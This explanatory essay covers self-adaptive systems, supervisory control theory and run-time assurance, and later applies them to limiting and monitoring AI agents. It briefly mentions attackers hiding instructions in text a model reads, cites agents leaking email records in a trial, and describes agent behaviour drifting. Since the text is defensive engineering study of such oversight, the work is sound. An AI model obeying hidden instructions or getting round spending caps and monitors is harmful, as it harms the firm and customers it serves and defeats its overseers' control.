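| Select Reliable | 0.09% | 0.6% | 11,040 | 1,988 |

Both strategies met the 1% limit on failed requests. Only Select Reliable met the 0.8% limit on failed alarm calls, but it cost about 11% more than Retry. Since cost matters only after the system has met the other two requirements, Select Reliable was the better strategy in this test.

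The large improvement over no adaptation is convincing, but the difference between the two strategies on alarm calls is less so. If Alarm 3 fails 18% of the time, three independent attempts should all fail about 0.58% of the time (0.18³). That is within the limit, so Retry's 1% failure rate may be partly bad luck. The alarm figures vary a good deal by chance, since 22% of alarm calls failed without adaptation although the service's failure rate was 18%.

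### Knowledge and hidden shared causes

All four steps use the shared knowledge, which is built from the record of past events and the goals, policies and models that people supply. It provides the information the steps need, such as each service's price and failure rate. At first, the failure rates may be the ones that providers advertise. The operator can replace them with its own figures as it gains experience, although those figures may become outdated if a provider changes its service.

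The knowledge may also leave out a connection between the parts. *Towards a Research Agenda for Understanding and Managing Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Weyns, Calinescu and colleagues, summarises a 2023 seminar of 30 researchers. It distinguishes uncertainty about the values in a model, such as a component's probability of failure, from uncertainty about whether the model represents the world correctly. Research on self-adaptation has dealt mostly with the first kind. More data can correct a failure rate from 4% to 5%, but a loop that only updates failure rates will never detect that two services fail together.

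In the Tele Assistance simulation, one failure does not make another more likely, because the example code draws a new random number for each call. Real outages last for a while, so if a service is down, two more attempts in the next second will probably fail too. Retrying is therefore likely to work less well in practice than in the simulation. Switching to another provider avoids this problem unless the same fault has affected both.

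The following calculation is illustrative and does not come from measurements. Suppose the home-care company uses two alarm services, each of which fails 4% of the time. If the failures are independent, both services fail at once

**0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, or 0.16% of the time.**

Now suppose that both services rent computers from the same cloud company, and that its faults bring both of them down 1% of the time. Each service still fails 4% of the time in total, so its own faults must account for the rest. If *q* is the chance that a service fails by itself when the cloud company is working, then 0.01 + 0.99 × *q* = 0.04, which makes *q* about 0.0303. Both services now fail at once

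**0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0303 × 0.0303 ≈ 0.0109, or about 1.1% of the time.**

This is nearly seven times as often. The company would stay within its 0.8% limit on failed alarm calls in the first case and exceed it in the second, although each service's failure rate is the same in both.

As a customer, the company cannot see the shared cause from outside. Metzger and colleagues explain that a customer who monitors only the servers it deals with gets an incomplete picture of a cloud service, because performance also depends on infrastructure behind those servers that may belong to another company. The customer would also need to know how that infrastructure is performing and what its owner has agreed with the cloud provider.

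The company may eventually see the pattern in its own records. The second service would fail in about 27% of the cases where the first had failed, rather than the 4% expected if failures were independent. After 30 failures of the first service, the second would have failed alongside it about eight times instead of once, and the company could start asking its suppliers questions. This works if the shared faults are short and frequent. If the 1% comes as a single outage of three and a half days a year, the records may show nothing unusual until the outage begins. It is safer to ask suppliers in advance which companies they depend on, and to have a different kind of backup, such as a direct telephone line to a nurse.

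### Language models inside the loop

In most of these examples, the loop follows rules or formulas that engineers wrote in advance. A *language model*, an AI model trained on large amounts of text, can now do some of this work. In *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed how such models might help at each step. They collected 5,874 papers published up to June 2024 and selected 219. Only three of the collected papers came from conferences on self-adaptive systems, so most of the benefits they describe are inferred from neighbouring fields.

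For monitoring, a language model can turn free-text error messages into structured records, look for unusual events and predict future ones. For analysis and planning, it can use information written in ordinary language, including a service's documentation. When a new medical service appears, for example, the model could read the instructions and propose a way for the home-care company to connect to it. A conventional loop would need an engineer to do this. A language model can also translate written descriptions into the formal models in the knowledge store. Li and colleagues see little benefit at the execute step, which is often simple. Robots are an exception, because they have to turn a general instruction into detailed movements.

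The review also describes several faults:

- A model may give different answers to the same question. In one test that Li and colleagues cite, six models gave unstable results on the logs of 16 systems, even with the setting for randomness at zero.
- A model may *hallucinate*, meaning that it produces false information. This is most serious when its output takes effect without a further check.
- Large models are expensive to run and often slow, which makes them less suitable for urgent responses.
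- Attackers can hide instructions in the text that a model reads. A loop that gives its model the replies of outside services is open to this kind of attack.
- It is difficult to explain why a model gave a particular answer, and sending data to an outside model may expose private information.

Newer models have probably reduced some of these faults, since the evidence is from 2024 or earlier. But a better model does not solve the problem of ownership. If the home-care company rents the model, the managing system that was meant to compensate for ungoverned parts now contains one. Li and colleagues warn that language models supplied as outside services add a new source of uncertainty. The model may also be a hidden shared cause of failure. If the medical service rents the same model, one outage could stop both the medical analysis and the loop that should respond when that analysis fails.

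One way to limit the risk is to keep the language model out of urgent decisions. *POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for a website. When the average response time rises above 750 milliseconds, a fast controller follows a fixed rule, such as reducing the quality of the site's responses to save computing power. Once the emergency is over, a language model studies records of past incidents and uses a predictive model to test possible actions, such as adding a server. A separate verifier rejects any plan that breaks a fixed limit, such as the maximum number of servers.

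POLARIS scored better overall than existing methods on one standard test system. On another, its median response time was 27.3% lower than the existing method's, and it made 87.1% fewer disruptive switches. Pandey and colleagues describe their evaluation as preliminary. The results are for the whole design, so they do not show how much the language model contributed.

Another approach lets a language model write the rules, but checks them mathematically before the system uses them. Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, tested this partly on simulated grids, where an agent must visit three places in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The model writes a short list of rules for choosing moves, and a program called PRISM calculates the worst-case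 probability that an agent following them will meet each requirement.

In one example, the agent had to reach the second place before the third with a probability of at least 0.8. The existing rules achieved only 0.793 on a new map, so the system rejected them. The model then wrote new rules that achieved 0.822, which the system accepted. On the grids the researchers had reserved for testing, the model's rules passed the check about 90% of the time, compared with at most 77% for other methods. Checking a stored list of rules was 15 to 103 times faster than calculating a new strategy for each map.

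If no list passes, the system normally postpones the task. A robot can often wait, but the home-care company would need a simple rule ready for a patient with a heart problem, who cannot wait.

The guarantee in this approach comes from PRISM's calculation, so it doesn't depend on the language model's rules being correct. It does require a correct description of the environment, including the 70% chance that a move succeeds. For the home-care company, that description would include the failure rates of the two alarm services and any connection between them. If the description treated the services as independent, the check would give a failure rate of 0.16% and approve a plan that actually fails 1.1% of the time.

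## What can be guaranteed when some events cannot be prevented

Engineers can make some guarantees without relying on failure rates. They list everything that each part of a system could do, however unlikely, and work out which actions to block so that no sequence of listed events ends in harm. Two alarm services that share a cloud provider are more likely to fail together, but the list includes that case either way. The drawback is that a rare event restricts the system as much as a common one.

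The method is *supervisory control theory*, which two control engineers, Ramadge and Wonham, set out in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). It was slow to win acceptance. Wonham, Cai and Rudie recall in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (2018) that a reviewer said the theory's basic models "have no place in control engineering". Ramadge and Wonham published the paper in the third journal they tried.

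### States, events and supervisors

The theory describes a system as a set of distinct *states* and the *events* that move it from one state to another. In an example from Ramadge and Wonham's survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), a machine is idle, working or broken down, and the events are starting a job, finishing it, breaking down and being repaired. The basic theory records the order of events but not their timing or probability. A *history* is any finite sequence of events from the starting state.

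The *supervisor* is a mechanism, not a person. It can prevent *controllable* events, such as starting a job, but not *uncontrollable* ones, such as a breakdown. After each event, it decides which controllable events to allow next, and it must allow all the uncontrollable ones. Reniers and Cai (2024) point out in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* that the system under control, not the supervisor, determines which of the allowed events happens.

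An event is uncontrollable if the supervisor cannot prevent it, even if someone else can. For example, a supplier decides when to raise its prices, but its customer's supervisor cannot prevent the increase, so for that supervisor it is uncontrollable, just as a storm would be.

### The controllability condition

Suppose the travel firm's agent buys hotel rooms from an outside supplier, and the firm refuses to pay more than the quoted price. The agent can pay a little extra for a *price lock*, which holds the price until the supplier confirms the room. The purchase has five states: idle, quoted, ordered without a lock, ordered with a lock, and charged over the limit, which is forbidden.

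| State | Event | Can the supervisor prevent it? | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | The agent asks for a quote | Yes | Quoted |
| Quoted | The agent orders without a lock | Yes | Ordered without a lock |
| Quoted | The agent orders with a lock | Yes | Ordered with a lock |
| Quoted | The supplier raises the price, so the quote lapses | No | Idle |
| Ordered without a lock | The supplier confirms at the quoted price | No | Idle |
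| Ordered without a lock | The agent cancels | Yes | Idle |
| Ordered without a lock | The supplier raises the price | No | Charged over the limit |
| Ordered with a lock | The supplier confirms at the quoted price | No | Idle |

The supplier can also raise its price while the agent is idle or has a locked order, but this does not change the state.

Let L be the set of all histories that are possible without a supervisor, and let K be the set that the firm wants to allow. If K contains a history, it must also contain every earlier stage of that history. Let Σᵤ be the set of uncontrollable events. K is *controllable* if

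**KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K**

Here KΣᵤ contains every allowed history followed by one uncontrollable event, and the intersection with L keeps only the results that can happen. The condition requires that if an uncontrollable event can follow an allowed history, the longer history is also allowed. Ramadge and Wonham proved that, for any nonempty K, a supervisor can produce exactly the histories in K if and only if K meets this condition.

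The firm might first try to allow everything except an overcharge. K then contains the history "ask for a quote, order without a lock". The supplier can raise its price at that point, and the resulting history is not in K. The condition fails, so no supervisor can allow exactly this set of histories.

*Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (Felli, Yadav and Sardina, 2016) describes an industrial machine that may break down whenever it is running. A rule that nobody may dismantle the machine is controllable, because dismantling it is the user's decision, but a rule that it must run without ever breaking down is not. An operator can therefore promise never to do something, but can promise that something will never happen only if the operator's own choices can prevent it.

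### Finding a safe supervisor

When K fails the condition, engineers can look for a smaller set of histories that passes. With a finite number of states, they can do this by removing states from the model:

1. Remove the forbidden states.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state. Repeat this until there are no more such states.
3. Remove the dead ends, meaning states from which the system can no longer finish a task. Engineers mark in advance the states that count as finished.
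4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The supervisor then blocks every controllable event that leads from a remaining state to a removed one.

In the purchasing example, idle counts as finished. The first step removes "charged over the limit". The second removes "ordered without a lock", because a price rise in that state leads to the overcharge. It keeps "quoted", because a price rise there only cancels the quote. The agent can return to idle from both "quoted" and "ordered with a lock", so there are no dead ends. Another round removes nothing more, so three states remain.

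The one event the supervisor has to block is ordering without a lock. It does this one step before the harm, while the agent still has only a quote. Once the agent has ordered without a lock, it is too late to prevent the overcharge. The agent is allowed to cancel, but the supplier may raise the price first.

The supervisor may have to act even earlier if an ungoverned part can do more by itself. Suppose the supplier could treat an unanswered quote as an unlocked order. An uncontrollable event would then lead from "quoted" to a removed state, so the algorithm would remove "quoted" as well, and the supervisor would have to stop the agent from asking for quotes.

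### Why the result is the most permissive

The algorithm removes a state only when it has to, so it avoids needless restrictions such as blocking every purchase to prevent overcharges. Step 2 removes states from which uncontrollable events alone can take the system to a state it must avoid. Step 3 removes states from which the system cannot finish a task without passing through such a state. Any supervisor that prevents the harm and lets the system finish its tasks must therefore keep the system out of all the removed states.

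A more general argument also shows that K contains a single largest controllable set of histories. When two controllable sets are combined, any history in the combined set came from at least one of the originals. If an uncontrollable event follows that history, the longer history is still in the same original set and therefore in the combined set, so the combined set is controllable too. The same reasoning applies to any number of sets, so combining all the controllable sets within K gives the largest one. The combination also preserves the ability to finish tasks, because a history that could be completed in one of the original sets can still be completed.

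The most permissive result may still be useless. If the supplier stopped offering price locks, the algorithm would return a supervisor that let the agent ask for quotes forever without buying anything. The algorithm would accept this supervisor because idle counts as finished. If the engineers gave "room confirmed" its own state and marked only that state as finished, the algorithm would remove every state, including the starting one. The firm would then know that it cannot buy rooms from this supplier under its present rule, and it would have to change the rule or switch suppliers.

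Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the theory with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each animal has its own doors, all one-way except for one cat door, which works in both directions and which the supervisor cannot close. The animals must never be in the same room, and they must always be able to get back to where they started. With five rooms for each animal, the model has 25 combined states. In the most permissive solution, either animal may leave its room first. If the cat leaves, the mouse has to stay while the cat roams the other rooms. If the mouse leaves, the cat has to stay, and the mouse may enter only the rooms from which it can return.

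### Forcing an event

A supervisor in the original theory can only block events, but many real controllers can also make them happen. Reniers and Cai call an event *forcible* if the supervisor can make it occur before any other event. An event can be forcible even if the supervisor cannot prevent it. In one of their examples, a controller can force a plane to land within 15 minutes but cannot prevent it from landing eventually.

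With forcing, the system can safely enter some states that the original algorithm would remove. A state may remain even if an uncontrollable event leads from it to a removed state, as long as the supervisor can force an event that leads to a remaining one. The algorithm must keep track of these states because a later round may remove the state that the forced event leads to. This extra work does not raise the worst-case limit on running time, which grows with the number of events times the square of the number of states.

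Suppose the travel firm's supervisor can always force a cancellation before the supplier raises its price. Cancelling returns the agent to idle, a safe state, so the unlocked order becomes safe again and the supervisor no longer has to block it.

But in a model without time, this is not much use. The supervisor gets no warning of a price rise, so it has to cancel every unlocked order before the supplier can do anything, including confirm the room. As a result, the agent may place unlocked orders but will never get a room from one.

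Forcing becomes useful when the supervisor can safely wait. Wonham and colleagues describe a version of the theory in which time passes in clock ticks and each event has an earliest and a latest time. The supervisor can force an event before the next tick. *Networked Supervisory Control Synthesis of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (2021) also allows an available forcible event to occur before the next tick, although the supervisor cannot normally stop time from passing.

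If the supplier promised to hold its price for 24 hours after an order, the agent could order without a lock and wait. Most rooms might be confirmed within a few hours, and the supervisor could cancel any remaining order in the 23rd hour.

This works only if the cancellation always takes effect in time, as any automatic response must. If the supplier can refuse a cancellation, the agent can only request one, and the engineers should not list cancellation as forcible.

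Reniers and Cai also tried forcing on a model of a small factory, where one machine passes parts to another through a buffer with room for one part. The original kind of supervisor sometimes has to stop the first machine from starting, because an event it cannot prevent might then break one of the factory's rules. The forcing supervisor can let the first machine start and, if necessary, force the second machine to start or force its repair.

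### Acting on partial information

So far the supervisor has been able to observe every event, but with ungoverned parts it often cannot. If two histories look the same to the supervisor, it has to make the same decision after both. Ramadge and Wonham call the resulting requirement *observability*. If an event is allowed after one history, it must not be possible but forbidden after another that looks the same. A supervisor with partial information can produce exactly the histories in K only if K is controllable and observable.

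Suppose the travel firm has enough money for one more room. The agent can buy it, or a branch office can buy it with a company card. The supervisor can block either purchase. If it sees both kinds of purchase, it can allow whichever comes first and then block the other, which is the most permissive safe policy.

Now suppose the supervisor gets no report when the branch uses its card. The supervisor then has two safe choices. It can block the card and let the agent buy, or leave the card open and stop the agent from buying. It cannot leave the card open and also let the agent buy, because the branch might already have spent the money when the agent places its order. There is no longer a single most permissive policy, so someone has to decide whose purchase matters more.

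Partial information also makes the calculation harder. A supervisor has to track the set of states that the system might be in, as Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors*. Five states can form 31 such sets, and 30 states can form more than a billion. *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2023) notes that a general method can keep the running time within a fixed power of the number of states when the supervisor has full information, but no such method is known for partial information.

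Engineers can recover a single best answer by accepting a stricter condition called *normality*, under which the supervisor may block only events that it can see. In the budget example, it would have to leave the branch's card alone and stop the agent from buying. Ramadge and Wonham apply normality to two vehicles that must never be in the same section of a one-way track with four sections. Because the supervisor cannot see every move between sections, the second vehicle has to wait at the station until the first reaches the fourth section, and one of the track's stoplights is never used.

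A later condition, *relative observability*, is less strict and lets the supervisor block events it cannot see. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) proves that this condition also leads to a single best answer of its kind.

Getting the missing information may be easier. If the branch reported each purchase before the agent could place another order, the firm could return to the more permissive policy without any new power over the branch. An operator negotiating with a supplier may therefore gain as much from prompt notice of changes as from a right to prevent them.

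### What the guarantee depends on

The number of states grows very quickly as engineers add parts. If the travel firm bought from 10 suppliers, and each purchase had five states, the combined model would have 5¹⁰ states, or nearly 10 million. With 20 suppliers, it would have about 95 trillion.

Engineers can build a small supervisor for each rule instead of a single large one for all the rules. Ramadge and Wonham describe a factory with three machines and a shared buffer, where the single supervisor has 96 states and a few much simpler supervisors working together achieve the same control. But supervisors that are each safe may together bring the system to a standstill, so engineers have to check the combination.

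Some large applications have succeeded. Wonham and colleagues cite the patient support system of an MRI scanner, whose model has more than six billion states. They also say that industrial uses were still few in 2018, mainly because the software was not good enough, but also because control engineers had little experience with such models.

*Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, 2020) compares several methods of calculating a supervisor on full models of real infrastructure and finds that the wrong method could run out of memory. It also identifies a class of loosely connected systems for which engineers can skip the calculation, because rules written in a certain form already make a correct supervisor. This shortcut is better suited to an operator whose suppliers rarely affect one another than to one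 running a power grid.

A faster computer cannot make up for an event missing from the model. Suppose the hotel supplier begins adding a cleaning fee to locked orders. The firm's model does not include this event, so the guarantee no longer applies, even though the calculation was correct. The supervisor makes matters worse by blocking unlocked orders, which sends every purchase through the state where the supplier adds the fee. If the engineers had listed the fee as an uncontrollable event, the algorithm would have removed the locked order too, and the agent would have bought nothing from this supplier.

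Engineers have to leave some conceivable events out of their list. If the list included the supplier charging the firm's card at any time, even the idle state would count as unsafe, and no supervisor could help. Each omission needs a good reason, such as a contract term or a technical barrier. A barrier is usually better. If the firm paid with a card that declined any charge above the quoted price, the supplier could no longer overcharge it, and the supervisor could allow unlocked orders again.

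People also have to decide which states to forbid. Ramadge and Wonham say they did not address how to specify the desired behaviour. If the firm forgets to forbid non-refundable rooms, for example, the most permissive supervisor will let the agent book them.

### Parts that learn

Engineers do not have to know how a part chooses among its possible actions. Felli and colleagues describe a mine whose truck may or may not break down on the way to the digging area. Their model includes both outcomes, and the controller that assigns jobs to the machines has to cope with either. They proved that finding such a controller is equivalent to solving a supervisory control problem. But this approach covers only the listed outcomes, and a part that learns may start doing something unlisted.

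One response is to learn the model as well. In *Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems*, Dai, Benini and colleagues (2017) adapted L*, a procedure that builds a model from answers to questions about which sequences of events are acceptable. Their method can produce a supervisor for a robot even without a prior model of the robot. If a robot's planned route proves impossible in the real environment, the system makes a new plan. They demonstrated the method with three robots.

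Replanning works when the first failure does little harm. A robot that finds its way blocked can try another route, but the travel firm may not get its money back after an overcharge. A learned model of a part may also become outdated as soon as that part changes again.

A guarantee is safer if it is based on what a learning part can do rather than on what it has done so far. Suppose the agent can affect the outside world only through four functions in the firm's own software: ask for a quote, order with a lock, order without a lock, and cancel. The supervisor can block any of these, so they are controllable events regardless of why the AI model chooses them. The guarantee against overcharges doesn't depend on the model choosing well, so it holds even if the provider retrains or replaces the model, although the new model may still book the wrong hotel.

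This protection ends if the firm gives the agent a general-purpose web browser. The agent could then accept new terms, open an account or buy from a supplier that the engineers had never considered, using the same few clicks and keystrokes. The engineers could list the clicks, but not everything that a click might do on a website that someone else can change. For an agent like this, the firm needs limits that it can enforce without a complete model.

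## How limits are enforced around a part that cannot be inspected

Engineers who put unverified software in charge of a car or an aircraft have a similar problem. They cannot examine every decision that a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples) might make, but they can check each action just before it takes effect and replace it if it is dangerous. This is called *run-time assurance*, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) is a tutorial on it.

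### The Simplex architecture

The simplest version is the *Simplex architecture*, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. It has four parts:

- The *untrusted controller* normally runs the system. It may be a neural network, a large program or a human pilot.
- The *monitor* watches the state of the system and the action that the controller proposes.
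- The *fallback* is a simpler behaviour that engineers have verified, such as braking to a stop.
- The *switch* passes on the controller's action while the monitor finds it safe, and otherwise applies the fallback.

Engineers have to verify the monitor, the fallback and the switch, but not the controller. They can therefore replace the controller without repeating the safety proof, which is useful when the controller belongs to someone else. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outside researchers control its robots over the internet with their own programs. Verifying every program would take the staff too long, so the laboratory treats each one as a black box and adjusts its commands only as needed to prevent collisions.

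The guarantee covers only safety. A car with a very poor controller would brake constantly and never reach its destination. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present run-time assurance as a supplement to some confidence in the controller, not a replacement for it.

### When the switch has to happen

A state can be harmless now and still make harm inevitable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it can no longer avoid the crash. They define the *safe set* as the states from which the system will stay within its limits from then on. In a Simplex design, these are the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe, so better brakes make the set larger.

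The supervisor must switch to the fallback while the system is still inside the safe set, because outside it the fallback may not prevent the harm. The travel agent's unlocked order was already outside the safe set, so the supervisor had to act one step earlier.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s², and the brakes take hold 0.5 seconds after the monitor orders the switch. The distance it needs is

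**speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.**

The monitor must therefore switch at least 50 metres before the obstacle. A later switch leaves too little room:

| Distance when the monitor switches | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 50 m | Stops 10 m short |
| 50 m | 40 m | Stops just at the obstacle |
| 45 m | 35 m | Hits it at about 7 m/s |
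| 40 m | 30 m | Hits it at 10 m/s |

An engineer who forgot the delay would set the monitor at 40 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at half its original speed.

A real monitor needs a wider margin. If it checks the car every tenth of a second, the car moves 2 metres between checks, so a car that is 51 metres away at one check is 49 metres away at the next. The standard algorithm in the tutorial predicts the state that the proposed action would produce by the next check, and allows the action only if that state is safe. If an untrusted controller also accelerated at 2 m/s² during the delay, the distance needed would rise to about 54 metres.

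The calculation also depends on the fallback working as expected. On a wet road that halved the braking to 2.5 m/s², the car would need 90 metres to stop. If the monitor were still set to brake at 50 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Engineers can plan for the worst road they expect, but then the car will brake unnecessarily early on a dry one.

A machine more complicated than a car may have no simple formula for its safe set. Engineers can calculate a set in advance, which makes the check quick, but the calculation may be too hard, or the resulting set may be much smaller than necessary. Alternatively, the system can simulate the fallback from its present state while it runs, and check that the simulated path breaks no limit and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aircraft. This works better for complex systems,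 but the predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go.

Simulation also lets an unverified program propose the escape route, because the monitor checks each route before relying on it. If a new route fails the check, the system can follow the last one that passed.

The system also needs a rule for returning to normal. *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers* (Pearce, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model racing car that leaves its normal mode when an obstacle comes within 1.2 units. It can return to that mode only after six clear readings in a row, so a single faulty reading cannot send it back to full speed.

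Sudden switching can jolt passengers and wear out equipment. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that avoid this by changing each command only as much as safety requires. They say these filters behave smoothly, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists rapid back-and-forth corrections among the problems of a common type of filter. Both find that such filters need more computing while the system runs, and the 2026 paper prefers Simplex where computing power and time are limited.

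### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters applies this design with a human pilot in place of the untrusted controller. According to Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, it combines a digital terrain map with the aircraft's position and velocity. The system predicts the path a recovery would take and acts when that path, with a safety margin, would meet the ground. According to Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force, the system first prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, starts a climb at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control.

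In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn. Hobbs and colleagues report that his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor, in another aircraft, ordered him three times by radio to recover. The system pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognized the danger in time but could not control the student's jet.

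The designers made the system wait as long as it safely could. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

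Pilots wanted final authority over their aircraft, so the test team at first let them override the automatic manoeuvre at any time. According to an account by Mark Skoog, published by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, an override lasting 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of altitude, so the team locked out the pilot's control of roll and yaw (tilting and turning the aircraft) during the manoeuvre. The pilot could still pull the nose up harder, within limits, and could always turn the system off with a switch on the control stick. Letting pilots stop the automation but not steer against it seems the right choice when a small correction can defeat the fallback.

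Before the system entered service, ground collisions were a major cause of death. Fabara (2012) counts 34 such accidents among US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If those tests were independent and typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.18%.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The individual cases are persuasive. For example, Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada and came round only during the automatic pull-up. But calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system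 failed to prevent. The laboratory's statement that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from these collisions describes its capability, and the count of saves does not confirm it.

Other forces have judged Auto GCAS's record good enough to adopt the system. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two types of jet, and JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports a contract for Israel's F-16s.

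### Limits around a software agent

The same four parts can surround an AI agent:

| Part | Fighter aircraft | Travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | The pilot | The rented AI model |
| Monitor | Software that compares the recovery path with the terrain | Software that checks each request to book or pay |
| Fallback | Roll upright and climb | Make no booking and pass the case to an employee |
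| Switch | The flight control software | The payment software, which carries out only approved requests |

The checks should be outside the agent. If the travel firm merely instructs the model to spend no more than €500 on a booking, it is relying on the untrusted part to enforce its own limit. A payment card with a €500 limit avoids this, provided the agent cannot change the card's settings.

*Permissions* determine which actions the agent can take. The travel agent needs to search fares and place bookings, but not to delete customer records or open new supplier accounts. The firm does not have to monitor the use of permissions it never grants, so withholding unnecessary ones is the easiest protection. The firm can also withdraw a permission later, but this may not stop work already in progress.

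Spending limits resemble the braking calculation when information arrives late. Suppose the firm will accept at most €10,000 of bookings a day. If the payment software checks each booking before it goes out, it can enforce this limit exactly by refusing the booking that would exceed it. But suppose the firm learns what the agent has spent only from supplier reports that are 30 minutes old. If a *rate limit* holds the agent to €2,000 an hour, it may have spent another €1,000 since the latest figure. The monitor must therefore stop new bookings when the reported total reaches

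**€10,000 − €2,000 per hour × 0.5 hours = €9,000.**

The rate limit caps how fast the agent can spend. Without it, the agent could spend any amount in half an hour, however low the threshold was set.

*Reversible actions* let the firm correct mistakes afterwards. The firm could let the agent place free holds on seats by itself but require a separate check before a hold becomes a purchase. Refundable fares cost more, but they let the firm cancel a bad booking for a refund, provided someone notices the mistake before the refund period ends.

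When several components work together, each needs limits that fit those of the others. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* combines Simplex with *contracts*, in which each component guarantees something about its output if certain assumptions about its input hold. For example, the travel firm's payment software could guarantee that no charge exceeds the supplier's quote, assuming the booking software passes on the correct quote. If a supplier changed the format of its quotes, that assumption might fail, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The firm therefore has to monitor the assumptions as well as the guarantees.

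### Runtime monitoring of language models

A permission system that judges each request separately can miss harm that builds up across several requests. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of five $4,800 transfers to the same account that each look normal but together amount to fraud. A running total would catch this pattern, but an agent's behaviour can also drift, for instance after a model update, while every action remains authorised.

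Marín and Chaudhary propose a system called RiskGate that would keep such a history. It allows an action only if

**S ≥ B + ε**

where S is an estimate of the agent's ability to act correctly, B is an estimated upper bound on the risk that a single action does not reveal, and ε is a safety margin. B has three components. One measures how far the agent's recent behaviour has moved from its usual pattern, another measures unequal treatment of groups of people, and the last looks for risky sequences of actions. RiskGate's automatic adjustments can only make the rules stricter, and its last resort is to shut the agent down.

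The paper proves that its method always has a permitted response available. Shutting down counts as a permitted response, so the proof does not show that the agent can keep working safely. The paper presents continued safe operation without a shutdown as a hypothesis to be tested.

Marín and Chaudhary have written the RiskGate software and worked through two attack scenarios mathematically, but they leave measuring its performance to later work. They cite a two-week laboratory trial in which researchers documented eleven failures by AI agents, including the disclosure of 124 email records. They also cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which agents' performance began to decline after a median of 73 interactions. These results suggest that agents need monitoring over time, but they do not show that RiskGate would catch the failures or avoid false alarms.

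*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) addresses the problem with *runtime verification*, which checks a system's behaviour against precise rules while it runs. The paper describes three layers of checks for a language model. The first looks for forbidden words or patterns in the model's output. The second applies rules from the field the model is working in, including rules about the order of events. The third tries to predict violations before they happen.

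Researchers have already built systems of these kinds. According to Ferrando, one called RvLLM checks a model's answers against expert rules. If an answer breaks a rule, RvLLM makes the model try again or decline to answer. Another, Pro2Guard, represents an agent's behaviour as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe state. Like the failure rates in the home-care example, those probabilities may be wrong if the agent changes.

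Ferrando proposes using language models in the monitoring. A model could, for example, predict that a car will probably brake when a pedestrian stands near a crossing. Enforcement would remain formal, and the monitor would discard any prediction it could not verify and rely on what it had observed. He presents this as a research programme and reports no experiments.

For now, the travel firm has better reason to rely on a hard spending cap than on a statistical estimate of the agent's risk. Statistical monitoring could still reveal drift that a cap would miss. The firm could first use it only to issue warnings, and count the false alarms before letting it block any bookings.

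### Where the protection fails

A monitor can prevent only the harms it checks for. Auto GCAS compares an aircraft's path with the terrain, so it cannot prevent a collision with another aircraft. The Air Force developed a separate system for that. Likewise, a spending cap will not stop the travel agent from booking the wrong city or sending a passport number to the wrong hotel.

Adding monitors can create conflicts between them. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to enter forbidden airspace. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first may avoid the ground by entering the forbidden airspace. A single monitor that considers both dangers can choose a better manoeuvre, but it takes more time and money to develop.

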